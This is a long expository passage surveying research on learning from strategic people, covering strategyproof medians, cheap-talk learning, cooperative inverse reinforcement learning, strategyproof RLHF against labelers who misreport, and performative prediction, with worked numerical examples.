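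The natural alternative is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to the reports. Developers use it to combine model updates from many users because a few extreme updates can't move it far. But *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2021) shows that it isn't even approximately strategyproof. Each report pulls on the estimate with the same strength at any distance, as with the ordinary median, but in several dimensions a user can also change the direction of the pull. If the estimate moves more easily in some directions than in others, the user can gain by aiming the pull somewhere other than their true position. With many users, this gain stays below a fixed factor that depends on how the users' positions are spread.

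According to *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026), the coordinate-wise median has the best worst-case guarantee of any strategyproof rule that treats people alike, for three or more people and any number of dimensions. A rule that treats people differently can do better with four people in three or more dimensions, but this advantage disappears as the population grows. The guarantee depends on the distance measure. If distance is the largest gap on any one coordinate, *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in ℝᵈ* (2025) shows that the coordinate-wise median stays within 3 times the optimum.

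Absolute error also stops being safe from manipulation when one person supplies several data points. This is common, because people who rate search results or a language model's answers usually rate many of them. Suppose that one person's true labels are 1, 1 and 0, another's are 0, 0 and 1, and the learner has to choose one number for all six. Choosing 0 or 1 gives the same total error, and the learner breaks ties in favour of the smaller number, so it chooses 0. If the first person reports his 0 as a 1, the learner chooses 1, which matches two of his true labels instead of one.

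For this case, Dekel and colleagues propose project-and-fit. The learner finds the best fit to each person's data separately, replaces that person's labels with the fitted values, and then fits everyone's replaced labels together. No one has a reason to exaggerate, because the learner has already done it for them. The total error can be up to three times the minimum. For example, if one person has 51 zeros and 50 ones and another has 101 ones, their separate fits are 0 and 1, and the tie goes to 0. This is wrong for 151 labels, whereas 1 would be wrong for 51. They prove that no strategyproof method without payments can guarantee a smaller factor, even with two people. Project-and-fit is no longer strategyproof for a line that need not pass through the origin.

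Payments would solve the problem for any loss function. If each person pays an amount equal to everyone else's total error, his own error plus his payment equals the total that the learner wants to minimise, and honest reports minimise that total. But charging internet users for their data is rarely practical, and groups can still collude to lower one another's payments.

### When people want something other than the truth

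All these methods assume that a person's true value is also the prediction he wants. Strategyproofness only removes the incentive to misreport what one wants. If the shop manager who needs 4 crates wants 9, he reports 9, and the median of 2, 9 and 9 is 9. He has reported his preference honestly, but the learner gets a false figure for demand.

*Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that knows about such a motive and allows for it. A user holds a private dataset and sends the learner a dataset that may differ from it. The user faces no penalty for sending a false one, and the learner cannot check it. With the true data, the learner would choose the model w\*. The user would prefer w\* + b, and both sides know the bias b. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the chosen model and its own ideal. The learner also knows in advance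 how likely each value of w\* is. The approach follows a 1982 theory by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which sending a message carries no penalty, whether it is true or false.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, w\* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and b is 0.1. Precise, honest reports can't last, because if the learner believed the user's data, the user would send data that point to w\* + 0.1. The learner would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the user would add 0.2, and so on.

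A vague report can last, however. Suppose that the user reveals only whether w\* is below or above 0.3. The learner then chooses the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A user with w\* = 0.3 wants 0.4, which is exactly halfway between the two, so he doesn't mind which he gets. Users with a lower w\* prefer 0.15 and those with a higher w\* prefer 0.65, so all of them truthfully report which side they are on. For a general bias, the dividing point t has to satisfy

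t + b = ½ [ t/2 + (1 + t)/2 ], so t = ½ − 2b

This is above 0 only if b is less than ¼. With a larger bias, every user would claim to be on the high side, so the learner does best to ignore the reports. With a smaller bias, users can sustain at least two distinct reports, and the maximum number of reports is the largest n for which 2bn(n − 1) < 1.

| Bias b | Distinct reports | Dividing points | Learner's average squared error |
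|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.083 |

The ranges are widest at the high end, where the user's motive makes his reports least credible. This vagueness also hurts the user, whose average loss is the learner's plus b², or 0.041 at a bias of 0.1. If he could commit to sending his true data, his average loss would be 0.010.

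More information can reach the learner when the model has several parameters, because the user and the learner may disagree about only some of them. Suppose a user wants a higher weight on income but agrees with the learner about everything else. If the income weight carries no information about the other parameters, he can reveal those exactly and be vague only about income. For some symmetrical distributions of w\*, such as a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, the user can communicate useful information however large the bias is. But finding the user's best report is NP-hard in general.

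Aryal and colleagues mainly consider a biased system, such as a shop's recommender that favours the shop's own products, and a user who shapes his data to counteract the bias. The mathematics is the same whichever side is biased, because only the gap between the two ideals matters. They tested their algorithms on four datasets with two kinds of model. The user's average gain was positive in all eight combinations, but in seven of them the reported spread was larger than the gain. This gain was measured against a learner that ignores the user's data, so it doesn't show how he would have done by reporting truthfully. The theory also requires the learner to know the size and direction of the bias, which may be hard to find out from data that the biased party supplies.

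### People who come back

A person who deals with the learner repeatedly may accept a loss now to teach it something false. Suppose a seller learns what price to charge by observing a buyer who comes every day and values the product at €10. The seller tries a price of €8. A buyer who thinks only of today buys and gains €2. If he refuses, he loses the €2, but the seller may conclude that €8 is too much and charge €4 from tomorrow. Suppose also that each day counts 0.9 times as much to him as the day before, perhaps because he may stop coming. Saving €4 a day from tomorrow is then worth 4 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = €36 to him today, so he refuses.

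Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, reduce this temptation by making the learner slower. If the seller uses each day's answer only after 29 days, the saving is worth €1.88 today, and refusing no longer pays. In general, let γ be the weight of each round relative to the one before, and let payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If the learner waits D rounds before it uses an answer, the most that a person would give up now to mislead it is

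γᴰ + γᴰ⁺¹ + … = γᴰ / (1 − γ)

To bring this below 0.05, the learner has to wait 51 rounds if γ is 0.9 and 757 if it is 0.99, so it must learn much more slowly when people are more patient.

Even with the delay, people may still mislead the learner whenever they lose less than the limit by doing so. The learner therefore also needs a method that tolerates small errors. A simple design runs D copies of such a method in rotation, so each learns from every D-th round. Haghtalab and colleagues often do better by holding the rule fixed for a batch of rounds and then updating it on the whole batch.

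The learner's loss is measured as regret, its total shortfall compared with the best fixed rule against people who think only of the present. For pricing over T rounds, regret grows roughly as √T + 1/(1 − γ), so patience adds a fixed amount and the average shortfall per round still shrinks towards zero. For strategic classification, patience instead multiplies the bound on regret by the fourth root of 1/(1 − γ), so moving from γ = 0.9 to 0.99 raises the bound by a factor of about 1.8.

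These results assume that the learner commits to its schedule and that people know the schedule. A seller who promised to wait 29 days but dropped the price early would give the buyer a reason to refuse again. Slow updating also has a drawback that the model omits. If demand drifts for reasons unrelated to the buyer, the seller spends 29 days charging an outdated price.

### Anticipation and coordination

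In a large population, one person's report hardly changes the model, but they may still anticipate how everyone else's reports will change it. In *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms*, Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2025) sort people by how far ahead they think. A level-1 person best-responds to the current model. A level-2 person assumes everyone else is at level 1, predicts the model the learner will fit to their data, and best-responds to that model. Higher levels continue in the same way.

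Suppose that a bank retrains every month, and that the next cutoff is 300 + θ/2 when applicants respond to a cutoff of θ. Starting from 500, level-1 applicants move the cutoff to 550, then 575, then 587.5. Level-2 applicants foresee the 550 and respond to it at once, so the cutoff moves from 500 to 575 and then to 593.75. Both sequences approach 600, because when applicants respond to a cutoff of 600 the bank sets 600 again, and looking ahead from there changes nothing. Zhu and colleagues prove that any mixture of levels leads to the same final model, provided that people's data do not respond too strongly to changes in the model. If each round multiplies the distance to the final model by r when people are at level 1, the factor is rᵏ when they are at level k. Looking further ahead than others therefore brings no lasting benefit, since everyone ends up with the same model.

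People who coordinate can change which model the process ends with. Suppose the learner wants to predict labels accurately, and people can change their labels but not their features. They all want the predictions to follow some function g(x) instead of the truth. One person who reports g(x) achieves nothing, but if everyone does, the learner fits g. The benefit can be as large as the gap between the truth and g.

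The group can gain from coordinating only if its goal partly overlaps with the learner's. If the goals coincide, selfish behaviour already produces the best model for both. If they are exactly opposed, the learner cancels any gain from steering when it refits the model. In the label example, both sides care about the predictions, and the learner follows the false labels because it aims to be accurate.

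A larger group isn't always better off. Zhu and colleagues simulated a lender that trains on real credit data while a group of borrowers misreports a single feature, such as age. When the group's aims were directly opposed to the lender's, its members did best when the group was tiny, because the model then hardly reacted to them. In another simulation, the group aimed for a target model and chose its false data assuming that 30 per cent of people would take part. When more people took part, the group pushed the model past the target. These simulations assume that members coordinate. They don't test whether real groups would hold together, given that members may have to give up the response that would be best for each of them individually.

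### What changes when the aim is damage

In the theory of data poisoning, the learner usually trains on the attacker's data as if it were genuine. Aryal and colleagues contrast this with their own learner, which takes into account why somebody would have sent the data. Chen and colleagues think planning for saboteurs is often too pessimistic, because people with ordinary motives will supply clean data if the learner gives them no reason to lie.

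The median no longer ensures honesty when someone wants to sabotage the estimate, but it still limits the harm. If the person who holds the 9 doesn't care whether the estimate is near 9, he can report 0 and pull the median from 4 to 2. He cannot push it below 2 or above 4, whereas he could move the mean as far as he liked. A delay of 29 days deters a buyer because refusing costs him €2 today, but it won't deter someone a competitor pays to refuse. To guard against such people, the learner has to limit how much of the data any one person can supply or change.

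## Theory of learning goals from people who know they are observed

A viewer who finds a documentary mediocre may still give it five stars so that the streaming service will suggest more documentaries. She and the service both want it to suggest films she likes, but her rating is still a strategic signal because she chose it to influence what the system would infer. In the shop, budget and pricing examples, people misreported to get something the learner would not otherwise have given them. A system whose only task is to find out what people want and provide it has no such conflict with them, but people who know it is learning still have a reason to choose their actions to influence what it infers.

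### From watching to teaching

In reinforcement learning, a developer writes a reward function, which scores how good each outcome is, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from a person's behaviour and works out which reward function would make that behaviour sensible. If someone walks past two cafés to reach a third, the program favours reward functions that score the third highly. This inference assumes that people do what is best for their goals, or nearly so.

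Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that this assumption rules out teaching. A person who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches doesn't show it where the spare coffee is, or what to do with a pot left on the hot plate. If she wants the robot to make good coffee later, she should show it these things now, even though doing so slows her down.

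Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning models this situation as a game between a human and a robot. The human knows the reward parameter θ, and the robot knows only the probability of each value. They see each other's actions, and both receive the human's reward. The human therefore benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, although the rules require neither. The bias b that made a user's reports vague in the theory of conflicting interests is zero here. Teaching is still difficult because the human can communicate only through her actions, which also have direct consequences.

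Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A person makes two items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two staples when θ is below ½, two paperclips when it is above ½, and one of each only when it is exactly ½. A robot that expects this behaviour and sees two staples concludes that θ lies between 0 and ½. It acts on the average, ¼, and makes 90 staples.

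Now let θ be 0.49. Her two staples are worth 1.02 and the robot's 90 staples add 45.90, which makes 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is 51.00. She has given up 0.02 to gain 4.10. For θ below ½, this pays whenever

1 + 50 > (2 + 90)(1 − θ), so θ > 41/92

By symmetry, one of each is her best choice for every θ from 41/92 to 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. The example proves that a helpful person should sometimes depart from what would otherwise be best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that developers should expect experienced users to do this, and warn that wrong assumptions about users are a notorious source of software failures.

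They also simulated a person who steers a robot across a map with areas of different value. In one example, the natural route went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest, whereas the teaching route visited both good areas. Over 500 randomly drawn goals, teaching gave the robot a better estimate of the goal and led it to make better choices later. Teaching worked best when the robot expected the person to make a moderate number of errors. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a route. If it expects perfect behaviour, many goals predict the same route, so the teacher cannot show it which of those goals is right.

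*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster algorithm that solves larger games and no longer requires a perfectly rational human. In these solutions, too, the human teaches the robot. But a jointly optimal solution describes what two players would do if they could agree on a strategy beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program the human, and they leave open how a person and a robot would arrive at matching strategies on their own.

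### What one apple shows

A mismatch between the two strategies can mislead the learner. Suppose a person has one of two equally likely goals: either only apples matter to her, or apples and pears matter equally. With the first goal she always picks an apple. With the second she naturally picks either fruit half the time. After seeing her pick one apple, the learner should believe

P(only apples matter, given an apple) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × ½) = ⅔

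A person who values apples and pears equally, and wants to teach this, always picks a pear, since she likes it just as much and it rules out the goal of getting only apples. A learner that expects teaching can therefore treat an apple as proof that only apples matter. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) recommends pairing a person who teaches with a learner that expects it, on the grounds that people already draw stronger and faster inferences from one another this way. But if a person who values both fruits equally was acting naturally, she picks an apple half the time, and the learner is then certain of the wrong goal.

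In the table, each combination's score is the squared difference between the learner's probability for the first goal and the true value, which is 1 if the person has that goal and 0 otherwise.

| The person | The learner expects | Probability of the first goal after an apple | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches | Teaching | 1 | 0 |
| Teaches | Natural behaviour | ⅔ | 0.06 |
| Acts naturally | Natural behaviour | ⅔ | 0.17 |
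| Acts naturally | Teaching | 1 | 0.25 |

If they had to name one goal, both learners would guess the first goal after an apple and the second goal after a pear. They differ in confidence. A learner that is two-thirds sure has a reason to ask a question or bring a few pears as well, while a learner that is certain has no reason to do either.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that this order, with ties possible, holds in every game where person and learner share the same payoff. When the person teaches, a learner that expects teaching does at least as well as any other, because it is the best response to her. A learner that expects natural behaviour does at least as well with a teacher as with a person acting naturally, because teaching means choosing actions that help that learner. When the person acts naturally, the learner that expects this does at least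 as well as any other. Mistaking teaching for natural behaviour is therefore never worse than mistaking natural behaviour for teaching. The result also holds at higher levels of look-ahead reasoning, where a learner that assumes people reason one level too high does no better than one that assumes they reason one level too low.

The literal assumption isn't best in every population. In the fruit example, the learner that expects teaching has the lower average loss if more than 60 per cent of people teach. The case for the literal assumption is that a developer rarely knows this percentage, and that wrongly expecting people to teach can cause a larger error than wrongly assuming they don't.

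Milli and Dragan reused data that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected in 2016 to see how real people behave. Sixty people moved through a grid of coloured tiles to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or lost them 2 points a step, and the participants knew which. One group earned points only for their own route. The other group also earned whatever points a later learner scored in a different grid after watching their route. People in the second group often visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles.

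Milli and Dragan fed the routes to two programs, a literal one and one that expected teaching, which tried to infer which colours were safe. As the theory predicts, the program that expected teaching did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal program did with people who were teaching. But even with people who were trying to teach, the literal program did slightly better than the other, though the difference was not statistically significant. With simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the program that expected teaching had done better.

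Part of the explanation is that people differ. The teaching model described only 70 per cent of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the accuracy of the program that expected teaching fell to 90 per cent, while that of the literal program hardly changed. The literal program would still have been less accurate, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified. The participants believed they were teaching another person, and people who know they are teaching a machine may behave differently.

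An obvious remedy is a more accurate model of how people teach. Milli and Dragan tried a half-and-half mixture, which predicted the routes much better, but the program's inferences did not improve. They prove that better prediction can even make inference worse. Suppose three people are making jam and six are baking pies, and each picks one fruit. Two jam makers pick apples and one picks a plum, while two bakers pick plums and four pick pears. An exact model of these choices has a third of each group picking plums, so a learner that thinks jam and pies are equally common concludes that a plum picker is equally likely to be making either, although two of the three plum pickers are baking. A model that wrongly has two-thirds of bakers picking plums leads the learner to the correct odds, because the model's error cancels the learner's mistaken belief that the two goals are equally common.

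Milli and Dragan suggest focusing on robots that people find easy to teach. A simple learner whose conclusions people can predict may serve them better than a sophisticated one.

### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) infers a reward function from people's judgements of a system's behaviour. Developers use it to train language models, among other systems. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the method as a loop of three processes. The system acts and improves its behaviour by reinforcement learning on the current reward function. People compare pairs of short samples of this behaviour and say which they prefer. A program then refits the reward function to their preferences. For a language model, each pair usually consists of two answers to the same question, and the people who compare them are called labelers.

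The usual statistical model, named after Bradley, Terry and Luce, links the comparisons to the rewards r of answers A and B:

P(labeler prefers A to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

If option A's reward is higher than option B's by 1, a labeler prefers A 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95 per cent of the time. More consistent choices are therefore fitted as a stronger preference, so a labeler can gain influence by choosing more consistently than her real taste warrants.

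Labelers know that they are training a system. A labeler who has no disagreement with the developer may still reject the better of two answers because it contains a habit she wants the system to lose. Others may want the system to favour their own tastes or opinions over other people's. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues argue that fitting one reward function to many people's comparisons is largely a problem of social choice, the theory of how to combine individual preferences into one decision. In voting, the best-known case, people can gain by misstating their preferences.

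### What a labeler can gain by lying

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k labelers who each compare n pairs of answers that the developer has fixed in advance. Each labeler weights several features of an answer and wants the final system to serve those weights. A strategic labeler chooses between answers as someone with different weights would. The developer wants the system that benefits the labelers most in total.

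Their simplest example has two labelers and two possible answers. The first labeler cares only about brevity and the second only about sources, each with a weight of 1. Answer A scores ½ on both features, while answer B scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on sources. With honest labels, A has a total value of 1 and B has ¾, so a system that maximises total value learns to give A, and the first labeler's benefit is ½. If she instead answers as though she disliked sources, with a weight of −1, A's apparent total falls to ½ while B's remains ¾, so the system gives B. Her benefit rises to ¾, and the second labeler's falls from ½ to 0. The same lie can work against a method that maximises the benefit of the worst-off labeler, because it makes her look worst off under A.

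Both methods first estimate each labeler's weights separately. A developer can instead pool all the comparisons, but this has a similar weakness. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that standard RLHF implicitly ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it. Suppose three labelers rank the answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer B falsely rank C above A, A drops to 6 points and B wins.

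A single labeler can do much more damage than this. Suppose that nine of ten labelers each give accuracy a weight of 1, and the tenth cares only about mentions of his football club. Answer A scores 0.99 on accuracy. Answer B is inaccurate, but scores 0.01 on the club and 1 on rhyme, which nobody cares about. If the tenth labeler claims to give rhyme a weight of 9, B's apparent value is 9, against 9 × 0.99 = 8.91 for A. The system learns to give B, and the group's total benefit falls from 8.91 to 0.01, all of which goes to the tenth labeler.

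Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that one strategic labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad under one existing method. This worst case requires the honest labelers' preferences to be so mild that one person's largest permitted claim outweighs all of theirs combined. If the developer capped every weight at 1, the tenth labeler could not overturn the other nine, but anyone with a real strong preference would also count for less.

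### What honesty costs

Removing every incentive to lie can lose just as much value. Suppose that each of ten labelers has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that labeler and almost nothing to the others, and that a compromise answer is worth 0.99 to everyone. The compromise has a total value of 9.9, while any favourite has a total of about 1. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a voting rule has at least three possible winners, uses no randomness and cannot be manipulated, it must always follow one fixed voter. Such a rule never picks the compromise here, because nobody ranks it first. Choosing at random whom to follow doesn't help, for the same reason. The only other option that randomness adds is a choice between two answers fixed in advance, and both may be worthless to everybody.

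Kleine Buening and colleagues treat labelers as voters in this way to prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible benefit, however many comparisons each labeler makes. The median avoids this limit when estimating a single number because everyone prefers an estimate closer to their own, which rules out most of the rankings the theorem depends on.

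The proposed method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, restricts the problem so that the median can be used again. The developer calculates a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) for each labeler separately, which is the set of weights that would make that labeler's answers most probable, along with a margin of error. For each feature, the developer then takes the median weight across labelers. Because the estimates are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians. The method judges each system by the medians in that range that are least favourable to it, and chooses the system with the highest benefit.

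The crucial assumption is that the system can raise or lower each feature, on average, without affecting the others. If the weights were known exactly, the best system would then maximize every feature with a positive median weight and minimize every feature with a negative one. Suppose three labelers put weights of 1, 1 and −1 on humour. The median is 1, so the system is as funny as possible, and the third labeler can't change this by claiming a weight of −5.

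With a limited number of comparisons, the method is only approximately strategyproof. Chance errors can give a labeler who mildly likes humour a negative estimated weight, and she can guard against this by exaggerating. The most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The comparisons also have to cover every kind of system a lie could produce, whereas ordinary guarantees for RLHF require them to cover only the best system.

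The bound on the group's loss has two parts, which grow roughly as

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

Adding labelers reduces the first part, which comes from using the median instead of the mean, but increases the second, which comes from estimation error. If the developer doubles the number of labelers, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part constant, so the total number of comparisons rises eightfold.

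Assuming that features are independent is a strong assumption. For example, an answer can't be both as short and as detailed as possible. The example of brevity and sources also violates the assumption, because the system can't combine the brevity of B with the sources of A. If it could, both labelers would want that answer, and the first would have no reason to lie.

The first part of the bound also depends on the median approaching the mean in a large group. This happens if tastes are spread evenly around the mean. But suppose that 60 per cent of labelers give humour a weight of −1 and 40 per cent give it a weight of 4. The mean is 1 and the median is −1, and adding more labelers in the same proportions doesn't bring them closer. The method would remove the humour, although the group as a whole would gain from more of it.

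Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that a labeler's benefit is a weighted sum of known features, that honest comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, and that the labelers represent the population the system will serve. They leave more complicated reward functions and other models of preference to future work. Some other researchers use payments to keep labelers honest, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider this impractical in many settings.

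All of these methods also assume that an honest labeler has a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* that labelers often have none. They cite sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, made up preferences on the spot from contextual cues, and understood identical questions differently. These problems are common in judgements about values, where developers most need the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore want researchers to establish whether the labels measure preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

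## Theory of models that change their own data

Labelers, teachers and loan applicants all try to influence a learner, whereas drivers who follow a navigation service unintentionally change the traffic it predicts. When predictions change the outcome in this way, it is not obvious that a correct prediction exists.

### A forecast that confirms itself

The 1954 replies to Morgenstern's doubts about economic forecasting rest on the theorem that if the outcome depends continuously on the published forecast, at least one forecast comes true. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) applied this theorem to prices. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leader or towards the candidate who is behind.

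Suppose a pollster finds privately that 56 per cent of voters support a candidate. Each point above 50 in the published forecast adds 0.2 points to the candidate's support. If the pollster publishes 56, the candidate gets 57.2. If the pollster publishes 57.5, the candidate gets 56 + 0.2 × 7.5 = 57.5, so the forecast is right.

The general proof uses a graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting vote on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 100 per cent. The curve of results starts on or above the diagonal, because no vote is below 0, and ends on or below it, because no vote is above 100. An unbroken curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast equals the result.

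If the outcome jumps as the forecast changes, there may be no forecast that comes true. Suppose everyone stays away from a festival if the forecast says it will be at least half full, and everyone comes if the forecast is lower. Any forecast of attendance will then be wrong. When the jumps are small, as with votes, which come in whole numbers, some forecast will still be right to within the size of the largest jump. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a more serious limit in a model of markets under uncertainty. Even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

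The curve can also meet the diagonal more than once. This can happen if depositors withdraw their money from banks they expect to fail. A published 2 per cent chance of failure may keep them calm and prove correct, while a published 95 per cent chance may start a run and also prove correct. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either forecast, and no way to find them without knowing the curve.

### Distribution maps

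*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) founded the field and brought the question into machine learning, where a model may have thousands of parameters and the developer rarely knows how people will respond. Its main device is the distribution map, D(θ), which gives for each model θ the distribution of features and outcomes that arises once that model is in use. If a bank charges a high interest rate to applicants its model rates as risky, the higher payments make them more likely to default, so a harsh model causes more defaults than a lenient one. Strategic classification is the special case in which people's best responses to the model determine the map.

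A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model θ\* is performatively stable if

Risk(θ\*, D(θ\*)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ\*)) for every θ

so a developer who collects the data that follow its deployment and retrains on them gets the same model back. A stable model beats every rival on the stable model's own data. An optimal model beats every rival when each rival faces the data that it would have produced itself.

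### The coin example

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which might stand for a pupil's next test. The feature x is +1 if the pupil did well last year and −1 if not. The chance of passing is ½ + (μ + εθ)x, the model predicts ½ + θx, and the loss is the squared error. μ is the effect of last year's performance on its own, and ε is how strongly the prediction affects the result, perhaps because teachers encourage the pupils the model favours. Let μ be 0.1 and ε be 0.25.

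A model with θ = 0 predicts 50 per cent for everybody. Strong pupils then pass 60 per cent of the time and weak ones 40 per cent, so retraining gives θ = 0.1. Using that model raises the strong pupils' pass rate to 62.5 per cent, so the next retraining gives 0.125, and the one after that gives 0.13125. Each new θ equals μ plus ε times the old θ, and the sequence converges to μ/(1 − ε) ≈ 0.133. At that value, the model predicts a 63.3 per cent pass rate for strong pupils, which matches their actual pass rate.

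This stable model does not have the lowest performative risk, which works out as

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

and is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.2.

| θ | Prediction for strong pupils | Share who pass | Loss from chance | Loss from wrong predictions | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 0.2400 | 0.0100 | 0.2500 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 62.5% | 0.2344 | 0.0006 | 0.2350 |
| 0.133 (stable) | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 | 0 | 0.2322 |
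| 0.2 (optimal) | 70% | 65% | 0.2275 | 0.0025 | 0.2300 |

Even a forecaster who knows that the chance of passing is p has an average squared error of p(1 − p), which is largest when p is ½ and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. The optimal model predicts 70 per cent for pupils who pass 65 per cent of the time. This exaggeration adds 0.0025 to its loss, but it also moves the pass rate further from ½, which reduces the loss by 0.0047. The optimal model therefore has a lower loss than the stable model because it makes pupils more predictable, even though it describes them less accurately. Weak pupils are worse off, with a pass rate of 35 per cent under the optimal model, compared with 36.7 per cent under the stable model and 40 per cent when θ is 0.

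Retraining would also move the school away from the optimum. If it deployed θ = 0.2 and retrained on the results, it would get θ = 0.15, and further rounds would bring θ back to 0.133.

### When retraining settles

Retraining can be written as a rule that turns each model into the next:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₜ))

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if three quantities are in the right proportion. The sensitivity, ε, limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If two models are a distance d apart, the distributions they produce are at most εd apart, measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that cases must be shifted to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when either the model or a case moves by one unit. The strong convexity, γ,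 sets a minimum curvature for the loss. As a function of the model's parameters, θ, the loss bends upwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative γ.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. The data produced by two models a distance d apart differ by at most εd, so at any given θ the slopes of the two average losses differ by at most βεd. Because each loss curves by at least γ, its slope changes by at least γ per unit of distance in θ, and the two minima are therefore at most βεd/γ apart. This means retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. If one of the two is the stable model, retraining leaves it unchanged and moves the other closer every round. With a factor of ½, as for the bank whose next cutoff was 300 + θ/2, ten rounds reduce the distance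 to less than a thousandth of its starting value.

When people respond more strongly than this, retraining can fail even though a stable model exists. For a single number and squared loss, γ and β are both 2, so ε has to be below 1. Suppose a service predicts how many cars a minute will use a road, and a prediction of 40 would be correct. If each extra predicted car reduces the actual count by half a car, a prediction of 48 leads to 36 cars. Retraining on the latest count gives predictions of 36, 42 and 39, which approach 40. If each extra predicted car reduces the count by one and a half, a first prediction of 42 is followed by 37, 44.5 and 33.25, and the swings keep growing.

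Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show that without strong convexity, retraining can fail however weakly the data respond to the model. In one of their counterexamples, the loss is βyθ, θ can be anything from −1 to 1, and the outcome y is εθ. The loss is linear in θ, so its minimum is always at one end of the range. A positive θ makes y positive, which moves the best fit to −1. That makes y negative, which moves the best fit to 1. Retraining then jumps between the two ends for ever, unless it starts at exactly 0. Without smoothness, a tiny change in the data can alter the slope of the loss sharply and move the minimum a long way, and they show that retraining can fail here too.

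"Performative Prediction" also bounds the distance between any stable model and any optimal one by 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change when a case moves by one unit. If people hardly respond to the model, ε is small, so a developer who retrains until the model stops changing ends up close to the optimum, even though retraining doesn't aim for it.

### Simulated borrowers

To test retraining, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues simulated borrowers who respond to a credit model. They started from 18,357 real credit records, 45 per cent from people who had defaulted. Borrowers could change three of the ten features in each record: the share of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of property loans. After each retraining, every borrower shifted each of these features by ε times the model's weight on it, in the direction that lowered the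 predicted risk of default. These changes were all gaming, because they did not affect anyone's actual chance of defaulting.

Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. In a version with only two features, the stable model for a small ε was close to the optimum.

The theorem guaranteed convergence for only one of the tested values of ε, 0.01. With γ set to about 0.054 and β at least 2, the limit on ε was at most 0.027. The features had a standard deviation of 1, so at ε = 0.01 a borrower shifts a feature with a weight of 1 by only a hundredth of a standard deviation. But in many cases the condition is stricter than necessary. A variant that takes one small gradient descent step on the current data, instead of retraining fully, also converged for small values of ε, although none of those values met the theory's condition for this variant, which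 is stricter than the one for full retraining.

The simulation can't show whether real borrowers respond weakly enough, because it assumes that everyone knows the model's weights and reacts to them exactly. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) say they know of no distribution map built by deploying a range of models and recording how people responded to each.

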